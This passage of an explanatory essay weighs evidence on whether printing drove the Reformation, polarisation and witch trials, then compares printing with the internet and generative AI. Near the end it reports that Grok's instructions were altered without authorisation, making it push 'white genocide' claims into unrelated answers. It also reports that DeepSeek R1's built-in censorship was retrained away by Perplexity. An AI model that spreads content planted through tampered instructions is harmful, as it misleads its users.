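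This doesn't follow very well from the history of printing. The 130 years of religious conflict ended in 1648 with the Peace of Westphalia, more than a century and a half before the Congress of Vienna. As Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ (2017) explain in *Witch Trials*, that settlement returned every territory in the Holy Roman Empire to the denomination it had on 1 January 1624, and kept it there even if its prince later converted. Rival churches then had much less to gain by competing for territory. If the danger now is polarisation inside democracies, an arrangement that lets hostile groups live side by side seems closer to what is needed than an agreement among great powers. Such an agreement can prevent wars between states but has little to do with quarrels among voters.

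Hierarchies have not been especially peaceful either. Prospect's *Want to understand how history is made?* (2017) points out that Europe's top-down states repeatedly fought one another for territory and loot after the wars of religion. Kling adds that the five powers of 1815 did not form a hierarchy among themselves, and that the period Ferguson calls the peak of hierarchy included the Second World War and the mass murders of Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

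Ferguson's plan would rely on five states, including Russia, which he accuses of using American social networks to disrupt an election. Russia has since invaded Ukraine. Ferguson conceded to The Hindu that the plan already looked harder than it had a year earlier, but said he had no better one.

### Do networks explain the conflicts?

The journalist David Goodhart (2017), in *Only connect*, enjoyed the book but doubted that networks explain as much as economics, population or social class. His best example is Ferguson's account of the American and French revolutions. Ferguson says similar ideas spread through similar clubs and letters in both countries, but the outcomes differed because the networks had different structures. One difference he mentions is that France had a large, illiterate peasantry and America did not. Goodhart replies that this is a difference between two societies, and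 that calling it a network structure adds little. The same objection could apply to Ferguson's account of the Reformation, which relies on towns and literacy.

In *Is It All About Networking?* (2018), a review of the book for the website Lawfare, the law professor Jeremy Rabkin objects that Ferguson collects cases in which networks succeeded instead of comparing them with cases in which challengers failed because they had no network. Reformers were active in France, Italy, Hungary and Poland as well as in northern Europe, and Rabkin asks whether Protestantism lasted in the north because there was more printing there. Christianity had spread through the Roman Empire without printing. He also points out that people can form a network because of what they already want to do, as when a criminal who has decided to rob a bank finds a driver and a safe-cracker.

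Rabkin's criticism is more damaging, because a collection of successes can't show that networks made the difference. Ferguson could still be right, but testing that would require comparing more connected people or places with less connected ones. Researchers have since done this for two of his claims, about polarisation and about witch trials.

### Has the internet made people more polarised?

If the internet were the main cause of polarisation in America, the people who use it most should have polarised fastest. *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2017) combined eight measures of polarisation among American adults into an index. The index and seven of the eight measures rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39.

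The same economists looked at Donald Trump's victory, which Ferguson says would not have happened without social media. In *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* (2018), they used face-to-face surveys to compare Trump's share of the vote with Mitt Romney's in 2012. The Republican share rose by about 8 percentage points among people who did not use the internet and fell by about 4 among those who did. The margin of error is so wide that the true gap could run the other way by 10 points. The surveys therefore give no sign that the internet helped Trump, but they are too imprecise to show that it hurt him. In the European elections in the 3G study, by contrast, populist parties gained as mobile internet spread.

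Such comparisons can miss indirect effects, because something that starts on Twitter may reach a 70-year-old through cable television. Boxell and colleagues accept this in a research brief for the Cato Institute, but say that indirect effects would have to be quite large compared with the direct ones for the internet to be the main cause.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most studies link heavier use of digital media to more polarisation, including studies designed to test cause and effect. Its evidence on contact between opponents is mixed. In one experiment, Twitter users who saw opposing views became more polarised, while in another, people who saw news from the other side on Facebook for two months became less hostile to that side. If seeing opposing views can make people more polarised, a lack of contact between opponents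 can't be the only cause of polarisation.

The most direct test of the homophily argument took place on Facebook during the American election of 2020. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to show more than 23,000 consenting users about a third less content from like-minded sources for three months. This had no measurable effect on the users' polarisation. For a related paper, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Hunt Allcott and colleagues got some users to give up Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarisation were close to zero.

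Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, suggest that the content of posts may matter more. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of their opinions to the right over seven weeks, but did not significantly change their feelings about the two parties.

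All these experiments changed what some people saw for a few weeks or months while everyone around them used social media as before, so they can't show what a country would be like without it. They do count against the simplest version of Ferguson's argument, in which people grow hostile because they hear mainly from their own side. The small effect on X came from reducing hostile posts rather than from showing people more posts from the other side.

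### Did witch-hunting follow the printing press?

One of Ferguson's examples of a dangerous idea spreading through a network is the belief that witches lived among ordinary people and should be burned. He says in the Daily Herald's *How Zuckerberg's Facebook is like Gutenberg's printing press* that this belief spread as widely as anything Luther wrote, and that witch-burning was more likely in places with more presses.

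Print spread the idea of prosecuting witches. In 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual that taught judges how to investigate and convict witches, and by 1650 printers in nine cities had issued 28 editions. In records from 553 central European cities, a city's first witch trial was more likely when more editions had come out in the previous ten years. An increase from about one edition to nearly three went with a 30% rise in the odds. But cities close to where the book was printed were no more likely to hold trials, and only five of the nine cities that printed it held any. Trials in neighbouring towns and good trade connections also made a first trial more likely.

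This is reasonable evidence that print helped witch-hunting to spread. But the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so it is hard to separate the book's effect from other changes across the region. The evidence also doesn't support Ferguson's version, in which burnings clustered around the presses. A judge could use the manual far from the shop that printed it.

Leeson and Russ think instead that Catholic and Protestant authorities used witch trials to compete for followers, by showing that their own church could protect people from the Devil. They collected records of more than 43,000 people tried in 21 countries, and of more than 400 battles between Catholics and Protestants, and found more trials where the two churches competed more intensely. Weather, income and the strength of the state mattered much less.

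Leeson and Russ's theory explains well when and where the witch trials took place. About 60% of the trials between 1520 and 1700 took place from 1560 to 1630, long after Kramer's book first appeared, and more than half were within 300 miles of Strasbourg, in the religiously divided middle of Europe. Spain, Portugal and Italy, where Protestants never gained much ground, had few. Italy's low number is awkward for Ferguson's argument because Venice was one of the great centres of printing. The records from the 553 cities only partly support Leeson and Russ. A city was more likely to hold its first trial after a decade with more religious battles, but less likely if it was close to the fighting.

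If Leeson and Russ are right, printing still contributed to the witch trials, because it had helped to spread the Reformation, which produced the rival churches. But officials who had something to gain from the trials would then have done more to cause them than a sensational idea passing from reader to reader.

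## Did printing have these effects, and what carries over to the internet and AI?

Shirky, Gurri and Ferguson all assume that printing was a major cause of the Reformation and the upheavals that followed it. Historians have long disagreed about this. In their classic 1958 history of the early book, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin called it ridiculous to claim that the press had produced the Reformation. More recently, economists have tried to settle the question by comparing towns that had early presses with towns that didn't.

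### Were towns with presses more likely to turn Protestant?

Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, recorded which cities in central and western Europe had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. Printers went to large towns and to the seats of bishops, where the Church, which paid them to print indulgences, was one of their best early customers. The raw figures are therefore misleading when they show that cities with presses were, if anything, less likely to turn Protestant.

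Rubin therefore controlled for population, universities, bishops, trade, and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich. With these controls, cities with early presses were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600. He found no clear difference for 1530, which is odd, since the press should have mattered most when Luther's ideas were new.

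Such a comparison can only allow for things that somebody recorded. Nobody knows, for example, how many people in each town could read before printing, and literacy could have both attracted printers and affected how a town received Luther. Rubin therefore looked for something that made a town more likely to have a press but had no other influence on its religion. He used the town's distance from Mainz, as Dittmar (2011) had done in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, a study of city growth.

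The method for casting movable type was a trade secret. It needed a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and nobody published instructions until 1540. Most early printers had learned the craft from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, and they spread outwards from Mainz. A town near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press than a similar town further away. If being near Mainz made no other difference to a town, economists can treat it a little like a lottery that gave some towns better odds of getting a press.

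Dittmar estimates that doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having an early press by about 4 percentage points, and left it about 2% smaller in 1600 than it would otherwise have been. If distance slowed growth only by making a press less likely, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of a press, which with Dittmar's unrounded figures is an extra 78 percentage points of growth over the century.

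In Rubin's version of this calculation, cities with presses were 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 points by 1600. His summary in the published article (Rubin 2014) gives only the 1600 figure, as at least 29 points. He thinks the effect faded because more towns acquired presses, politics became more important and the Catholic Church fought back.

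### How far to trust the Mainz method

These are very large effects to derive from small differences. The method divides by the small change in a city's chance of having a press, so it also magnifies any error. If cities near Mainz did slightly better for some other reason, the estimate would overstate the press's effect by many times that advantage.

Dittmar checked whether cities near Mainz were already growing faster before Gutenberg, and reports no significant relationship. But his estimate for 1400 to 1500 is larger than the one for the following century, and it is insignificant only because its margin of error is wide. An earlier version of the calculation, which compared cities within the same country, gave an estimate in the opposite direction. So the check doesn't rule out faster earlier growth. A second check is more reassuring. He replaced distance from Mainz with distance from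 Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, objects more generally that places close together tend to resemble one another, so distance from almost anywhere will seem to explain something. She simulated a country in which distance from one random point determined the outcome, then tested distance from a different random point. Distance from the wrong point was statistically significant in 94% of trials. She also reran an earlier study linking Protestantism to distance from Wittenberg, with 25 other places in Wittenberg's place. Distance from 24 of them seemed to matter, and towns closer to Rome appeared more likely to turn Protestant.

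Zhao ran that substitution only for Wittenberg, not for Mainz, so it doesn't directly overturn Rubin's result. She also argues that distance from Mainz can't have held printing back by 1500, because more than 120 cities had presses by 1480. This argument is less convincing, since most European towns still had none. But her simulations are a good reason not to rely on the size of Rubin's estimates. It is reasonable to think that presses helped Protestantism spread, and the plain comparison's estimate of about 10 points is a more cautious guess than 52.

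These findings are also limited geographically. Rubin's full comparison has to leave out Italy, Spain and England because, within each, every city in his data had the same religion. Most of his evidence comes from the Holy Roman Empire, the patchwork of states centred on Germany. By Dittmar's count, 56 Italian cities had presses by 1500, compared with 40 in Germany and three in England, yet Italy stayed Catholic and England did not. The historians Pettegree and Hall also doubt that events in Germany are a safe guide to the book's role elsewhere.

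### Printing and city growth

In Dittmar's plain comparison, which gives a smaller effect than his Mainz estimate, cities with early presses grew about 20% more between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without them, though they had shown no clear advantage in the century before. He thinks printing helped by teaching people to do business. Printers issued hundreds of manuals on arithmetic, exchange rates and bookkeeping, beginning with a textbook from Treviso in 1478. Books were heavy and spoiled easily in the damp, so the benefits stayed mostly in the towns that printed them.

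Nearly all the advantage went to ports. In a smaller group of cities with population figures for every century from 1300, those without a harbour gained too little from having a press to distinguish the effect from zero. This fits Dittmar's explanation, since a merchant in a port had more use for a table of exchange rates. But only 16 of the ports in that group had early presses, so the estimate for them is uncertain.

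In Germany, printing cities grew more slowly than others between 1500 and 1800, partly because the Thirty Years' War emptied many of them. Dittmar points out that printing had helped to spread the religious division behind the war. A city could gain commercially from the press and then lose from the conflict, which complicates Dewar's argument that countries did best by leaving printing alone.

### Luther's letters, visits and students

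*Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, 2020) is the most useful study for Ferguson's argument. It traces Luther's personal links with each of 300 cities in the Holy Roman Empire up to the end of 1522, counting the letters he sent, the places he visited and the students who came to Wittenberg. Of the cities with any such link, 36% were Protestant by 1530, compared with 6% of the rest. After allowing for printing, size, trade and other differences, the gap was 12.4 percentage points.

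Becker and colleagues compare Konstanz and Überlingen, two towns eight miles apart on Lake Constance. The towns were similar in size, free from the rule of a local prince, and without a press in 1500. Konstanz was the seat of a Catholic bishop, which should have made it harder to convert. But it had exchanged letters with Luther and sent five students to Wittenberg. One of them, Thomas Blarer, came home in 1523, joined a group of reformers and won a seat on the council. The town adopted the Reformation in 1527 and drove out its bishop. Überlingen, which had no letters from Luther and no students at Wittenberg, stayed Catholic. Luther's books had certainly reached Überlingen, because the town publicly burned them in 1521.

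A town that was already sympathetic may have been more likely to send students to Luther, so part of the 12.4 points could reflect existing opinion. Becker and Rubin's *Martin Luther's networks* describes simulations in which Luther's contacts alone could explain the spread of the Reformation only if he had been implausibly persuasive, and Wittenberg was too remote for trade routes to have spread it without him. The movement spread through both, as towns he had influenced passed it on to their trading partners.

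This partly answers Rabkin's complaint that Ferguson only collects cases in which networks succeeded. It fits Gurri's account less well. Adopting Protestantism was dangerous, and reading that the Pope was wrong was not enough to make towns do it. They seem to have done it where somebody local was organising, with a doctrine and a plan for the church.

### Who made printed books reliable?

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian of science Adrian Johns challenged Eisenstein's view that printing brought about fixity. He argued that early printed books were often unreliable. Printers pirated one another's work and corrected pages during a print run, so copies of the same edition could differ, as those of Shakespeare's First Folio (1623) do. Readers came to trust printed books because people worked to make them trustworthy. In London, for instance, the Stationers' Company, the guild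 of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who owned each title, and the Royal Society vouched for scientific reports.

Eisenstein answered Johns in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. She said she had claimed only that printed books were much more uniform than manuscripts, not that they were free of errors. A printer who found a mistake could issue a list of corrections that applied to hundreds of copies. She thought Johns had missed this because he concentrated on England long after the change from manuscript to print.

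Both are partly right. Similar copies made shared correction possible but didn't guarantee it. Johns's point matters more when comparing printing with a new technology, because it means reliability took a long time and people had to build it.

China's history also makes it harder to argue that printing breaks up authority. Chinese printers were using carved woodblocks by the ninth century and had movable type by the eleventh, about 400 years before Gutenberg, but no religious split comparable to the Reformation followed. Printing instead helped the imperial hierarchy train and recruit its officials. The government had the Confucian classics printed in the tenth century, and printing later helped candidates study for the civil service examinations.

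Comparing China with Europe can't isolate the effect of printing, because the two differed in too many other ways. For example, China had no single church with a monopoly on doctrine for someone like Luther to attack. But this difference supports the narrower reading of Gurri, in which new sources weaken authority when they break a monopoly.

### Which consequences belong to the technology?

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, offer a way to sort these cases. The three Google researchers complain that people compare AI with the printing press without saying which feature of the press they mean. They separate structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. For printing, they treat identical copies as structural and the break-up of the Church as contingent, since the break-up also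 needed translations of the Bible and princes willing to protect reformers.

The evidence from Italy, China and Lake Constance strongly supports the second half of this claim, but the first half is too simple. Qadri and colleagues write of thousands of perfectly identical texts, but Johns denied that printed copies were identical. Cheap copying was structural, while accurate copying depended partly on what printers and guilds chose to do. Qadri and colleagues accept that people can dispute which effects were structural.

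The table applies their advice by separating four features that a general comparison runs together.

| | Printing | The internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What becomes cheap** | Copies of a text | Copying, sending and finding texts, and replying to them | Writing a new text or answering a question |
| **Who can publish** | Printers, and writers they or a patron will pay for | Almost anyone online | Almost anyone online, including people who write badly or not at all |
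| **Who controls the channel** | Many small workshops, with local censors | Many websites at first, then a few large platforms | A few developers of leading models, plus anyone running a downloadable one |
| **Who or what composes the text** | A person | Usually a person | A model, at a person's request |

Shirky's argument about newspapers depends on the first row, because publishers had profited from the high cost of copying and delivery. Gurri's depends on the second and third, because authority weakens when many people can publish and nobody controls what they send. Ferguson's argument about conflict depends on the second row, in which more people can reach each other, while his plan to regulate the platforms depends on the third. None of the three writers relied on the fourth row, where AI differs most from both earlier technologies.

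Qadri and colleagues think the most important consequences of AI come from that row. A library catalogue or a search engine points to a document with an author and an address. A language model produces an answer from patterns in a vast number of texts, most of which the reader never sees. They regard this loss of provenance (knowing where a claim came from) as structural. In their view, models that look up documents before answering reduce the problem but don't solve it, because the user still reads the model's rewording of those documents.

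This seems right for an answer a model gives from memory. It is less convincing when the answer links to its sources, because a reader who follows the links returns to documents and authors. Whether people follow them depends on habits and design, so that part of the problem does not seem inevitable.

### What the three authors have made of AI

Shirky now works on AI in teaching at New York University. In the *New York Times* in August 2025, he argued that a take-home essay no longer proves that a student has done any thinking, and that universities should rely more on oral examinations and writing in class. He noted that this would bring them closer to medieval universities, where much of the teaching and testing was spoken. As in his essay on newspapers, an institution had come to depend on something being difficult, but this time he proposed a replacement, drawn from practices that existed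 before printing.

Ferguson has worried more about what AI does to people's minds than about whether it sets them against each other. In a Bloomberg column in 2023, he likened the new models to the arrival of aliens. By 2025 he was arguing in *The Times* that students who leave their reading and writing to chatbots will not learn to think, and that universities should set aside several hours a day for printed books, discussion and handwriting. This reverses his comparison with printing, because a machine that summarises books takes away some of the reason to learn to read that cheap books gave people.

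Gurri suggested in 2025 that AI may be the "tipping-point". His theory is consistent with two opposite outcomes. Authority should weaken further if AI gives the public even more material to attack institutions with, but something like the age of Cronkite could return if most people start to take their answers from a few systems.

The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis is more hopeful. In *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023), he borrows from Danish scholars the idea that the age of print was an interruption. Before it, people passed on stories and knowledge by word of mouth and changed them as they went, and online conversation has brought some of this back. Jarvis also argues for patience, since newspapers and the modern novel appeared only about 150 years after Gutenberg. He told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that generative AI might extend literacy by helping people who find writing intimidating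 to tell their own stories.

That is a real benefit, but it depends on the person having something to say and checking that the machine's text expresses it. Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher argued the opposite in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023. They thought AI would change human thought more than anything since printing, but in a different way. Printing, they argued, spread ideas that readers could follow and test, while AI produces results without showing how it reached them.

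### More publishers, or a few firms in control?

There is good evidence that AI lets more people publish. In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in less than three weeks. That September, Amazon limited people who publish their own books through its Kindle service to three new titles a day. Few authors had previously published fast enough to need such a limit. These cases also show that editors' time remained scarce. The pause at *Clarkesworld* kept new human writers from submitting too.

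The evidence for concentration concerns who controls a chatbot's answers. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation. No printer in 1520 could have altered every copy of a pamphlet in Europe overnight. Platforms such as Facebook could already change what their users saw, but other people still wrote most of the posts.

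Downloadable models make this kind of control harder. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download. The model avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, including the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. About a month later the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that would discuss them. This is closer to the Reformation, when a printer in another city could reissue a book that the local authorities had banned. But Perplexity could only alter a model that DeepSeek had paid to develop and chosen to release, while a sixteenth-century printer needed only a copy of the book.

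AI is spreading the ability to write while giving a few companies more influence over what people read, and the second change matters more for Gurri's argument. These companies compete, but so did the three American television networks, and their news was nearly identical. Qadri and colleagues worry that language models will create a similar appearance of agreement by obscuring disputes in the texts they learned from. Unlike those networks' viewers, though, chatbot users can ask for the other side of an argument.
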